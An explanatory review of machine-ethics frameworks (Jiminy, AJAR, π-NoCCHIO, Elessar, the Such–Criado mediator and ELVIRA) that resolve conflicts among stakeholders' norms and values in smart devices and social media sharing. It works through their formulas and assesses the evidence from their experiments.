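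2. It pools the arguments so that they can attack one another. Two preferred extensions result, one for collecting data and reporting the threat, the other for protecting privacy. Neither includes complying with the law, since collecting data without permission attacks it and it does not attack back.
3. It pools the norms, so that one argument can draw on several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together produce a new argument, that the speaker should comply with the GDPR. There are now three preferred extensions, so this stage makes matters worse.
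4. It applies norms of its own that rank the stakeholders according to the circumstances. The law outranks the manufacturer when the device collects data, and outranks the household when there is a threat. (Without a threat, the household would outrank the law.) One extension remains. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

Pooling the stakeholders' norms can also resolve a conflict. In a variant of the example, the law has no norm about the GDPR but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Jiminy can establish that this permission applies to the manufacturer only by combining it with the manufacturer's own norm about registration. Jiminy treats a permission as an exception to an obligation, so the privacy norm no longer applies. This leaves only one extension at the third stage, and the speaker reports the threat without anyone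 having to rank the stakeholders.

In the fourth stage, a stakeholder whose description of the situation loses to another's cannot rescue it with a priority that depends on that same description. Conflicts may remain after this stage. Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could then either leave the agent free to choose or pass on the obligations from as many extensions as possible without including a conflict. They do not decide between these options.

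The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially at each stage. A self-driving car might therefore have to use the best recommendation available when time runs out. For sensitive decisions, the researchers suggest stopping at the first stage that resolves every conflict, so that Jiminy favours one stakeholder over another only when it must.

### Agreement without consent

Liao and colleagues call the result a moral agreement, meaning that the accepted arguments form a set that can defend itself. No stakeholder has to consent. The household's norms alone would have led the speaker to protect the household's privacy. But once the law's argument defeats the privacy norm, the household's own reporting norm applies again, and the speaker passes on the recording because of it.

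The recommendation also depends heavily on the list of conflicts. The speaker complies with a data-protection regulation but does not protect its users' privacy. This is odd, and it happens because complying with the law and protecting privacy are listed as incompatible. A household that objected to this would need to challenge the list as well as the norms.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that fairness is an open problem. If the manufacturer and the legal system must submit their norms first, the user can read them before responding and may gain an unfair advantage. Jiminy also gives an attack the same weight whether it protects a trivial interest or a vital one, and people the designer has not listed as stakeholders, such as overnight guests in the user's home, have no arguments.

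The main advantage is that people can inspect the system's reasons. In the smart home, it can explain that the medical argument failed because the sensors showed recreational use, and that the objections from the family and the manufacturer failed because legality ranked first. It can also explain why it rejected the alternative, which is often what people want to know. Someone who disagrees can then dispute a particular fact, norm or priority.

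Alcaraz points out that this openness may discourage a manufacturer from taking part, because it might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies.

Somebody also has to write down every party's norms, and the stakeholders must predict which situations will be sensitive. Alcaraz reduces part of this work with a program that learns exceptions to a norm from behavioural data, but the norm itself must already be known. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns its priorities from a judge's feedback on individual cases. For example, the judge can teach it that rescuing people from the water matters more than not pushing someone off a bridge, and can later reverse this. Such an agent needs fewer rules at the start, but the judge still decides which reason takes priority.

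Liao and colleagues support Jiminy with worked examples and, in the journal version, proofs, including one that an accepted set never contains two contradictory obligations. They report no trial in a working device and no study of whether people understand the explanations or accept the recommendations. The proofs rule out some kinds of incoherent advice but give no reason to think a family would find the advice fair.

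### Training agents with judges

Alcaraz raises two further problems with Jiminy. Building and evaluating the arguments takes a lot of computation, and the system chooses before acting and cannot handle uncertain consequences. *AJAR* (2023) instead uses argumentation while an agent learns from rewards. Each moral value has its own judge, a program with a graph of arguments. Some arguments count in favour of the agent's last action, some count against it, and neutral ones only attack other arguments.

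After each action, the judge keeps only the arguments that apply in the current situation and computes the grounded extension. In the version Alcaraz describes, the judge's score is the number of accepted arguments in favour divided by the total number of accepted arguments in favour or against. If there are none of either kind, the score is ½. The designer can replace this formula.

For a judge of environmental sustainability, "high gas emissions" is an argument against an action, and the neutral argument "not often activated" attacks it. A machine that often runs with high emissions scores 0, because the only accepted argument is against it. If the machine is still high-emission but rarely runs, the neutral argument defeats the objection and the score rises to ½. Low emissions are an argument in the machine's favour and give it a score of 1. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the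 reward for the agent's main task, and the agent learns from the total.

The experiment applies this method to several learning agents that distribute energy in a simulated smart grid. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, had already tried judges that applied logical rules to the same problem. Their agents, which could consume, store, give away, buy or sell energy, learned to follow the judges' rules and adapted when the rules changed. Chaput and colleagues then proposed argumentation to handle conflicts between judges. Their results show that agents can learn from symbolic judges, but not whether judges do better with argumentation than with simple rules. A high score from a judge also doesn't show that residents would consider the distribution fair.

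AJAR also involves less argument between parties than Jiminy. Alcaraz, who helped develop AJAR, notes that each judge evaluates its value in isolation, so one judge's arguments cannot counter another's. He calls the way AJAR combines their scores largely arbitrary, and objects that it lets an agent trade compliance for success at its task. For example, if the total is a plain average of the task reward and one judge's score, an action that gets 1 for the task and 0.4 from the judge (average 0.7) beats one that gets 0.3 for the task and 1 from the judge (average 0.65).

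Alcaraz's successor to AJAR, π-NoCCHIO, has avatars like Jiminy's debate whether a norm applies in the current situation. It builds on an earlier design in which the agent learns separate estimates of each action's expected reward and expected number of norm violations. The agent discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward, so a large reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit. He tests π-NoCCHIO on a simulated taxi that must do its job while following norms such as a ban on speeding.

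## Elessar: choosing whose privacy or pleasure gives way

In π-NoCCHIO, a high reward cannot make up for breaking too many norms. Elessar, the framework behind the story of Frank, Grace and Harold, has no such limit, so its agents may break any norm if keeping it would be bad enough for the people involved. To judge this, an agent needs information on how much each outcome matters to each person, which the rankings in BOID and Jiminy leave out.

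Ajmeri and colleagues also object that a decision that all of Jiminy's stakeholders agree on is not necessarily fair. They want their agent to achieve high total utility while protecting whoever would otherwise do worst.

Frank's app, Gimli, can share a post with everyone, common friends, his companions or particular people, and the right choice depends on the context. When Frank goes to Yale for a mathematics competition, he ranks pleasure and recognition above privacy, so a public post suits him, and it also keeps his promise to his mother. When Harold joins Frank in Times Square, Gimli has to choose again.

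### Norms without enforcement

An Elessar agent gives each action a utility for each value of each person, which indicates how far the action promotes that value. These utilities take account of how well the action complies with the norms and what sanctions may follow, but Ajmeri and colleagues write that they "do not enforce compliance in Elessar." The rest of the procedure uses only the utilities, so breaking a promise counts like any other loss of utility, and a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it.

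This lets the agent act when two norms conflict, or when keeping a norm would harm the people it affects. But a norm protects someone only to the extent that the utilities reflect it. Grace, for example, has no utilities of her own in the Times Square calculation, because Gimli counts only the user and his companions. Her interest in Frank's promise affects the decision only if the designer builds it into Frank's or Harold's utilities.

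### How the agent compares options

Ajmeri and colleagues adapt VIKOR, a method for ranking options on several criteria, to turn these numbers into a choice. Serafim Opricovic introduced VIKOR in 1998 for planning complex systems. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, describe how engineers rank the alternatives and public officials accept or reject the result, whereas an Elessar agent does both.

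Every value of every person is a separate criterion, so two people with four values each give eight criteria. Each criterion has a weight that shows how much the person cares about that value. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. For each criterion, it finds the highest and lowest utility that any option offers.
2. It works out each option's weighted loss on that criterion: weight × (highest − actual) / (highest − lowest). The best option on a criterion loses nothing, and the worst loses the full weight. If all options are equal, nobody loses anything.
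3. It adds up an option's losses on all the criteria. The sum is S, the total weighted loss.
4. It takes the largest of those losses. This is R, the largest single weighted loss.
5. It rescales S and R so that the best option has 0 and the worst has 1, and mixes them: Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R).

The option with the lowest Q ranks first. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the total relative to the largest single loss. At 1 only the total matters, and at 0 only the largest loss does. Ajmeri and colleagues use 0.5, which is the usual setting according to *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter on such methods (Wang and Rangaiah, 2025).

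The agent takes the option with the lowest Q if that Q is at least a threshold, h, below the runner-up's, or if the option also has the lowest S and the lowest R. Otherwise the lead is too narrow to settle the choice, and the agent may choose any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. Ajmeri and colleagues say that h reflects the user's attitude to risk.

### Times Square in numbers

Frank gives a weight of 2 to pleasure and to recognition, and 1 to privacy and to security. Harold gives 4 to privacy and 1 to everything else. Only four of the eight criteria distinguish the options:

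| Criterion | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The other four have a utility of 0.5 whatever the agent does. If it tells everyone, Frank loses 0.5 on security and Harold loses the full 4 on privacy, so S is 4.5 and R is 4. If it tells only Grace, Harold loses nothing, but Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, which makes S 5 and R 2. The full results are:

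| Option | S | R | Q (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling only Grace has the lowest Q, so the agent chooses that option, and Frank gives up his pleasure and recognition so that Harold can keep his privacy. The choice also happens to satisfy both norms: Frank's promise to his mother and Harold's prohibition.

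This result depends on how much weight Harold gives privacy, and his prohibition doesn't guarantee it. If that weight were 2 instead of 4, and everything else stayed the same, he would still rank privacy above his other values, but R would be 2 for every option. The agent would then choose by S, which is lowest for telling everyone, at 2.5, so it would post Harold's location despite his prohibition. With a weight of 3, telling everyone and telling only Grace would tie. Harold ranks his values the same way in all three cases, so the outcome can't be determined without the numerical weights.

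The outcome also depends on the designer's settings. With the original numbers, telling only Grace wins if k is below 0.75, and telling everyone wins if k is above it. Wang and Rangaiah list this sensitivity among VIKOR's weaknesses, because people may question a result if nobody can clearly justify the chosen setting.

Ajmeri and colleagues do not give a value of h for this example. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33, so it is the sole winner only if h is no larger than that. Opricovic and Tzeng require a lead of at least 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, which is 0.5 for three options. By that standard, telling everyone and telling only Grace both remain acceptable. In the original method, the officials would then choose between them or negotiate. An Elessar agent could pick either one.

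Removing an option can also change the ranking, even if that option came last. Telling common friends ranks last, but it is the best option for Frank's security. Without it, telling everyone no longer falls short of the best option on that criterion. S becomes 4 for telling everyone and 5 for telling only Grace, and the two tie with a Q of 0.50. Opricovic and Tzeng find this effect logical if the ranking is seen as a competition. They add that a designer can avoid it by fixing the best and worst values in advance. For a phone app, this means deciding beforehand how good or bad any post could be for Harold.

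### Who is worst off?

Ajmeri and colleagues use R to apply maximin, but R is the largest loss anyone suffers on a single value, not the largest total loss anyone suffers. When only Grace hears from Frank, R is 2, although Frank loses 5 in total.

Ajmeri and colleagues do not add up the losses person by person, but anyone can do so from their table:

| Option | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | Larger of the two | R |
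|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If the larger personal loss replaces R, the result reverses. Telling everyone has a Q of 0, compared with 0.50 for telling common friends and 0.67 for telling only Grace. The agent would publish Harold's location because Frank, who loses on three values, would otherwise be worst off.

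The same thing happens with utilities instead of losses. In their experiments, Ajmeri and colleagues measure a person's experience as the weighted sum of his or her utilities. In Times Square, that gives:

| Option | Frank | Harold | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Only Grace | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 |

By this measure, telling only Grace has the largest total and the lowest minimum, so it is the utilitarian choice and maximin rules it out. Elessar picks it in the paper's own example.

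These figures also conflict with the claim that minimising S maximises total utility. The option of telling everyone has the lowest S but not the highest total utility. This happens because VIKOR rescales Harold's privacy and Frank's pleasure to the same range in step 2, before applying the weights, although Harold's privacy varies by 1.5 units between options and Frank's pleasure by only 1.

One defence of R is that a single severe loss may matter more than several moderate ones, especially if it is hard to undo. A public post about someone who wants privacy is hard to undo, so on this view protecting Harold is right even though Frank loses more in total. But R depends on how finely the designer divides people's values. If the designer combined Frank's pleasure and recognition into one value with a weight of 4, every option would have an R of 4, and S would break the tie in favour of telling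 everyone, even though Frank's situation had not changed.

Another remedy would be to treat each person as a single criterion, so that R actually compares people. VIKOR would then rescale Frank's and Harold's utilities separately, removing any information about which of them has more at stake. Telling everyone gives Frank his best available result and Harold his worst, and telling only Grace does the opposite, so with equal weights the two options would tie.

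A program can't follow the instruction "protect the worst-off" until its designer decides whether "worst-off" refers to a person's worst single loss or to their whole situation, and how to compare one person's situation with another's. None of this shows that Harold should lose.

### The survey and the simulated societies

To test the method on more varied cases, Ajmeri and colleagues simulated societies of Gimli users. They based the users on a survey of 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students first answered questions about how comfortable they were with sharing personal information and whether sharing it had harmed or could harm them. The researchers sorted them into three groups: cautious, conscientious (those who decide case by case) and casual.

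The students then imagined themselves in eight situations, including presenting a conference paper, hiking at night, being stuck in a hurricane and visiting a bar with a fake ID. In each, they might be alone, in a crowd, or with a co-worker, friend or relative. For each combination, they chose whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody. They later repeated the exercise with a note of which values sharing would promote or demote. The researchers relied on an earlier finding that a person's decisions in a few scenarios accurately predict their other privacy preferences.

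The simulation had 580 agents, ten for each student, and ran for 2,000 steps, three times over. At each step, every agent moved to a random place and chose a sharing policy. Ajmeri and colleagues compared Elessar with three other strategies:

- **Primary user only:** the agent follows its own user's preferences, which the researchers say is how location sharing works on social networks.
- **Conservative:** it chooses the most restrictive of the candidate policies.
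- **Majority voting:** it chooses the policy that most of the people involved prefer.

In a society with a mixture of privacy attitudes, the averages per interaction were:

| Strategy | Mean experience | Best experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
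| Majority voting | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over 100 steps, so a higher score means a smaller gap. Elessar also scored best on this measure, although maximin doesn't aim to reduce that gap.

Elessar most clearly improves the worst experience, which is about half as bad as under the next best strategy, though still negative. The mean is only about 2% higher than under majority voting, and the best experience is almost identical. In this simulation, then, protecting the people who did worst took very little away from the others.

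The conservative strategy has the worst results for the worst-off people, which is surprising because it is meant to avoid harm. A likely reason is that withholding information can also harm people. One student wanted to share their location with everyone when stuck in a hurricane with family, mostly for security. An agent that withheld it would protect privacy the student didn't want at that moment.

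Ajmeri and colleagues also ran societies in which one privacy attitude was more common than the others. The comparison with majority voting came out as follows:

| Most common attitude | Elessar, mean | Voting, mean | Elessar, worst | Voting, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.253 | 1.200 | −0.704 | −1.270 |
| Conscientious | 1.304 | 1.277 | −0.464 | −0.857 |
| Casual | 1.383 | 1.387 | −0.667 | −0.921 |

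In all three societies, the worst-off person had a better experience under Elessar than under any other method, and Elessar had the highest fairness score. Majority voting had a slightly higher mean experience than Elessar in the casual society. (The paper's closing discussion places this exception in the cautious society, but its results table places it in the casual one.) When most people are happy to share, outvoting the few who are not raises the average a little but leaves those few worse off.

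### How far the results reach

In the simulation, a person's experience is the sum over all of their values. Elessar improved the worst experience by this measure even though R covers only one value at a time. So R was a useful stand-in for the worst-off person on this data, even if it may not be in the Times Square example. But none of the other strategies applied maximin to whole persons, so we can't tell from the results how much better such a rule would have done.

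The experiments also lacked a true utilitarian strategy, because majority voting can miss the option with the largest total utility. A strategy that always chose that option would be very unlikely to have a lower mean than Elessar's. The experiments show that Elessar does better than voting, but not how much total utility is lost by protecting the people who are worst off.

Norms play little part in this evidence. The simulated agents choose based on place, privacy attitudes and value preferences, and the description of the set-up includes no promises like Frank's or prohibitions like Harold's. The experiments test how the agent balances people's values, and the claim that it handles norms well depends on the Gimli examples.

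The researchers set the utilities in advance to fit each student's answers. For example, one student wants to tell nobody about a conference attended with co-workers. This student gets a privacy utility of 1 if the agent tells nobody and 0.5 if it tells the co-workers, though no student reported feeling half as private in the second case. Elessar uses these numbers to choose an action, and the experiment uses the same numbers to judge that choice. A good score therefore shows that the procedure balances the given utilities well, but not that real users would be more satisfied.

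A real app would also have to get such numbers for everyone a post affects. Frank's phone, for example, would need a number for how much Harold values privacy, which Harold may not want to share.

Ajmeri and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They reply that the simulation uses real survey data, and that detailed scenarios prompted the students to answer more naturally than abstract questions would have. This makes the answers more believable, but people may still feel differently when a relative sees a real post. They answer the objection that the students may not represent the population by pointing out that they tested societies with different mixtures of attitudes. These tests show that the result doesn't depend on one balance of cautious and casual users. But the mixtures recombine the answers of the same 58 students, so they cannot show how, say, pensioners or people hiding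 from a violent partner would fare.

For the same reason, the statistical tests need careful reading. Ajmeri and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 and large effects for Elessar's advantage in worst experience and fairness. This is good evidence that the strategies differ inside the simulation, but using ten agents per student enlarges the simulated society without adding new opinions.

### Giving way to people who never do

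Suppose Frank's agent considers his uncle Harold's wishes whenever it posts, but Harold's agent considers only Harold's. Frank gives up pleasure to protect Harold's privacy when he wants to post, yet Harold's agent ignores Frank's preferences when Harold wants to post. Over many meetings, Frank loses in both situations, which gives him a good reason to switch to a selfish agent.

Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and consider this partly unavoidable. They suggest that sanctions from others, or a form of guilt within the agent, could limit the exploitation, but they leave both ideas to later research. Murukannaiah and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, had already sketched an agent that accumulates guilt. But guilt works only if the designer builds it in, so it wouldn't protect Frank from an app designed to be selfish. Ajmeri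 and colleagues report no experiment that mixes considerate and selfish agents, so the size of the problem is unknown. People can also gain an advantage by exaggerating how much they care about a value such as privacy.

### Replacing the preset numbers

The researchers knew early on that the utilities were a weak point. In the 2018 poster *Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues described a forerunner of Elessar called Ainur and a survey of 33 computer science students. They planned to collect data on a larger scale and use machine learning to discover what users value. Elessar's survey was somewhat larger, but its agents still do not learn.

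*Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) sketches one way for a location-sharing agent to do this. The agent would use the place to infer how sociable a situation is, then use that to infer which values the situation promotes. If Frank asked why it had shared his location, it could answer that the situation seemed sociable and therefore likely to bring him recognition. If Frank disagreed, the agent would correct its model. The paper reports no results for this proposal, but it would let users challenge the numbers that Elessar takes as given.

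*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) tests several methods for estimating what people value, using data about sustainable energy. Combining the methods in one order consistently worked better than combining them in another. An agent's estimate of its user's values may therefore depend on technical choices that the user never sees.

Users may also have no definite preferences to estimate yet. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out that people may not know their value preferences until they have to act on them, and may revise them on reflection. Harold might discover how much he minds only when he sees the post, in which case no survey could have supplied his weight of 4 beforehand. The paper, which three of Elessar's four authors co-wrote, still treats a fair, transparent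 and hard-to-manipulate way of combining values as a goal for future research.

### Giving reasons for a broken norm

According to the same 2026 paper, people may depart from a norm if they can justify it. An Elessar agent can break a norm but, unlike later agents, does not explain itself to the person who loses out.

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) adopts Elessar's distinction between a primary user and other stakeholders, and applies it to a program that decides whether a phone should ring. Suppose Alice's phone rings during a meeting. Bob's agent has a norm against taking calls in meetings and, without an explanation, would normally sanction her. But it also accepts a norm that urgent calls should ring. If Alice's agent explains that the call was urgent, Bob's agent may apply that norm and decide that she acted properly.

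Explaining an action can reveal private information. Alice, for example, may not want her colleagues to know who called or why. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), simulated agents called Exanna consider the listener's values when choosing which reasons to give. They kept more of their information private than agents that shared everything or shared the rules behind their decisions, and their society had a better average experience. At first they received more negative sanctions than the others, but they soon learned to give up their own goals when other agents rejected their reasons. These results again come from a simulation with no human listeners.

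Other successors change what the agent protects. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* avoids the problem with R by taking the minimum over each agent's whole well-being, and its agents learn to raise that minimum. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combine several ethical principles on the grounds that any one of them may give unintuitive results, but they note that the principles may then conflict. Elessar already has a small version of this problem in k, which sets how much everyone else may lose to protect Harold's privacy.

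## Sharing a photograph that shows several people

The students whose answers shaped Elessar's simulated users said what they themselves would share, but none of them had to deal with someone who wanted something different. Studies of shared photographs have put people in that situation. A multi-party privacy conflict arises when a photo, comment or event concerns several people who disagree about who may see it. For example, one person wants to post a group photo, but another person in it doesn't want a certain acquaintance, or anyone at all, to see it.

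Social networks mostly let whoever uploads a photo decide how to share it. The others in the photo can remove their name tags afterwards or try to reach an agreement by phone or message. In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such and Criado (2015) propose a program, called a mediator, that does most of this negotiating. It suggests a solution based on what people usually concede to one another, and everyone in the photo can accept or reject it.

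### Finding the disputed viewers

Each person in the photo first writes a policy for who should see it, as if the decision were theirs alone. The policy lists groups, such as family or close friends, and any individual exceptions. Two people rarely sort their friends into the same groups, so the mediator can't compare the policies directly. Instead, it checks whether each policy would admit or exclude each possible viewer, and reports a conflict wherever the results differ. Nobody can see the photo until the conflict is resolved.

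In the paper's example, Alice and Bob appear in a photo together. Alice has one group, "my friends" (Charlie, Dan and Eve), and wants to share the photo with everyone in it except Eve. Bob has two groups, close friends (Charlie and Eve) and family (Dan and Frank), and wants to share it with both. The mediator also has a score for how close Alice and Bob each are to each viewer, from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friend). Existing tools can estimate these scores from people's activity on a network.

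| | Charlie | Dan | Eve | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's closeness | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's closeness | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Alice's policy | share | share | refuse | refuse |
| Bob's policy | share | share | share | share |

Alice and Bob agree about Charlie and Dan, so the mediator only has to deal with Eve and Frank.

### Estimating who would give way

Asking people how strongly they feel about every viewer would be tedious, so the mediator infers this from their policies in four steps:

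1. For each of a person's groups, it finds the lowest closeness of any member who may see the photo. This is the group's strictness. If no member may see it, the strictness is 5.
2. It averages the strictness over all the person's groups. The result, S, is an estimate of how sensitive the photo is for that person.
3. It takes the difference between the disputed viewer's closeness and the strictness of the viewer's group. The result, I, estimates how important this viewer is to the person. If the viewer belongs to none of the person's groups, S takes the place of the strictness.
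4. It calculates the person's willingness to give way: W = ½ × [(5 − I) / (5 + I) + (5 − S) / (5 + S)].

Willingness is 1 if both estimates are 0, and 0 if both are 5. Anything above 0.5 counts as high. The mediator then applies three concession rules. A person with high willingness gives way ("I do not mind"). A person with low willingness who wants to share also gives way if someone else with low willingness wants to refuse ("I understand"). In all other cases, the person insists ("no concession").

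Such and Criado illustrate the second rule with a photo in which Bob is obviously drunk. Alice and Charlie very much want to post it because they had a good time that day, but they would probably understand if Bob objected. Under the rule, a person who strongly objects never has to give way to one who strongly wants to share.

If everyone has high willingness, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie. For Alice and Bob, the calculation goes as follows:

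| Viewer | Person | Wants to | S | I | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | Alice | refuse | 2 | 1 | 0.55 (high) |
| Eve | Bob | share | 2.5 | 2 | 0.38 (low) |
| Frank | Alice | refuse | 2 | 2 | 0.43 (low) |
| Frank | Bob | share | 2.5 | 0 | 0.67 (high) |

Alice gives way over Eve, and Bob gives way over Frank. Charlie, Dan and Eve therefore see the photo, and Frank does not. (The paper gives Bob's values as 0.34 and 0.71, which do not follow from its definitions, but the outcome is the same.)

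### Where the estimate can go wrong

Eve is the only person anyone excluded by name, yet the mediator concludes that Alice doesn't much mind if Eve sees the photo. It does so because Eve's closeness of 1 is only one step below the lowest level Alice allows. If Eve is a former partner or a gossiping colleague, Alice may care a great deal. The result would also reverse if Alice's closeness to Eve were 0 instead of 1. Alice's willingness would fall to 0.43, both sides would then have low willingness, and Eve would not see the photo.

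The formula treats strict and generous policies very differently. Someone who wants nobody to see the photo has an S of 5, so the second fraction is 0 and willingness can't exceed 0.5. That always counts as low, which gives this person a veto over every viewer. Someone who admits at least one viewer with a closeness of 0 in every group has an S of 0 and counts as flexible about everyone except viewers with a closeness of 5. This makes sense for a snapshot in front of a monument, but not for a picture advertising a charity run, which the person sharing it wants everyone to see. If each of her groups includes such a distant contact, the mediator would classify her as flexible even though she cares about reaching those viewers.

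People could also exploit the formula. Suppose Alice pretends that she doesn't want Dan to see the photo either. Her policy now allows only Charlie, which raises her S to 4 and lowers her willingness over Eve to 0.18. This keeps Eve from seeing the photo, but Alice has to exclude Dan, whom she was happy to include.

Such and Criado prove that the mediator never shares a photo with a viewer when doing so would be "detrimental" to someone in it. They define sharing as detrimental when that person wants to refuse and the mediator estimates that they are unlikely to give way. The proof therefore guarantees only that the mediator follows its own estimate, which protects Alice from Eve if the estimate is right.

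### What people said they would concede

Such and Criado tested the concession rules on 50 people recruited by email from universities and elsewhere. People are reluctant to show researchers their own sensitive photos, so each participant looked at ten photos of other people travelling, partying or on dates, and imagined being a particular person in each one. This gave 500 scenarios.

For each photo, participants first chose who should see it. The software then told them that one or more of the other people in the photo disagreed about a particular viewer, and described the participant's relationship to that viewer. For example, a participant who had chosen close friends might learn that the others wanted to include one of the participant's acquaintances. Participants then said whether they would give way.

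The researchers compared these answers with the results of four methods:

- **Concession rules:** the mediator described above.
- **Veto:** one objection is enough to exclude a viewer.
- **Majority:** the choice of most people in the photo prevails.
- **Uploader decides:** the usual practice on social networks.

The concession rules matched the participants' answers most often, followed by veto, majority voting and the uploader's choice. Such and Criado explain that majority voting does badly because people who want to share often reconsider when someone objects. Veto does better for the same reason, but it misses cases where the person objecting doesn't mind much.

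The "I do not mind" rule applied in 172 scenarios, "I understand" in 111 and "no concession" in 217. All three predicted people's answers about equally well, so the overall result doesn't depend on one easy type of case. Age, gender, occupation and concern about privacy did not significantly affect how accurate the predictions were.

This is more direct evidence than a simulation can give, because the answers came from people rather than from the numbers the agent uses to choose. But the test favours the concession rules, because Such and Criado designed them to predict whether individuals give way, while voting rules are meant to produce a group decision. The participants also weren't dealing with a real friend and had nothing to lose by being generous or stubborn. They said what they would do, but did not judge whether the group's final decision was acceptable.

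The study did not include bargaining, the main automated alternative. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (Such and Rovatsos, 2014) describes two agents that negotiate a joint policy. Each agent prefers policies that are close to its own user's and have few exceptions, which makes them easier to read. The number of possible deals doubles with every disputed viewer and exceeds a million at twenty, so the researchers developed shortcuts that search only the most promising ones. Such and Criado object that people are less rational in these conflicts than models of this kind assume.

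### ELVIRA: values and an explanation

The concession rules do not account for why someone might give way. Mosca and Such (2021), in *ELVIRA*, cite evidence that moral values are one reason, since some users consider how a post would affect others as well as what they would gain. In their design, each person in the photo has an agent, and the agents jointly choose an audience from those the users prefer and one additional compromise. Each audience can receive either the original photo or an edited version, such as one with a face blurred.

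For each audience, an agent calculates two numbers. The first is its user's utility. Each viewer has a weight, which is their closeness to the user divided by their distance from the user in the network, so a friend of a friend with a closeness of 6 has a weight of 3. For an unedited photo, the agent adds the weights of wanted viewers who are in the audience and subtracts the weights of wanted viewers who are not. It multiplies the weights of unwanted viewers by a number between −1 and 1 that represents how the user feels about a wider audience.

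The second number measures how well the audience fits the user's values. It uses four broad directions from Schwartz's theory:

- **Openness to change:** favours a compromise that nobody originally proposed.
- **Conservation:** favours the most private option.
- **Self-transcendence:** favours another person's choice.
- **Self-enhancement:** favours one's own choice or a gain in utility.

The agent gives 4 points to the user's most important value, then 3, 2 and 1 to the next three. It adds the points if the audience promotes the value and subtracts them if the audience demotes it.

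In the paper's example, Kay wants to share a photo fairly widely, Dan less widely and Zoe only with people very close to her. Kay ranks self-transcendence first, then openness, conservation and self-enhancement. By the published definitions, her own choice demotes her first three values and promotes only the last, so it scores −4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −8. Zoe's choice scores +4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2, assuming it gives Kay less utility than her own. Kay wanted the widest audience, but her concern for other people's wishes counts against her own proposal.

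Each agent multiplies utility by the value score, and the uploader's agent adds up the products for all the users. The audience Zoe chose has the highest total. ELVIRA then tells Kay that this is the best compromise and that her choice could harm the others, make them unhappy and fail to preserve everyone's privacy. It tells Zoe that she gets the audience she wanted and protects everyone's privacy. Mosca and Such tailor the explanations because people who don't get what they wanted mostly ask why their choice lost.

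Multiplying the utility by the value score causes a problem, because two negative numbers have a positive product. If Kay's audience were chosen, Zoe would lose privacy, and the choice would demote self-enhancement and conservation, the two values she ranks highest. Her value score would be −6. With a utility of, say, −5, the product would be +30, which would count strongly in favour of an outcome that is bad for Zoe in both respects. The paper describes no safeguard against this.

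Mosca and Such also prove that swapping the users' names doesn't change the result, so uploaders have no special advantage. But utility is a sum over viewers, so a person with 500 friends can have much larger scores than one with 20, and their wishes may dominate when the agents add up the scores.

### What people thought of ELVIRA

In simulated conflicts on samples of the Facebook network, a method that considered only utility produced the most utility, and one that considered only values produced the best fit with values. ELVIRA scored between them on both measures, roughly as one would expect from a product of the two. The user study is better evidence of whether people want such advice.

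Mosca and Such recruited 321 people online and analysed the answers of the 233 who passed every attention check. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three methods or to a fourth that copied Facebook by letting the uploader decide. In each of six imagined situations with colleagues, friends or family, participants chose an audience. The software generated two other people with different wishes and showed the assigned method's recommendation. Participants then rated how likely they and the others would be to accept it.

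People were significantly more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those based on utility alone or on the uploader's choice, but the effects were small (0.13 and 0.22). Their willingness did not differ significantly between ELVIRA and the method based only on values. The researchers then found an advantage for ELVIRA among people over 45, people with at most secondary education, those who use social media less than daily, and those less concerned about privacy. Searching many subgroups can turn up such differences by chance, so another study would need to confirm them.

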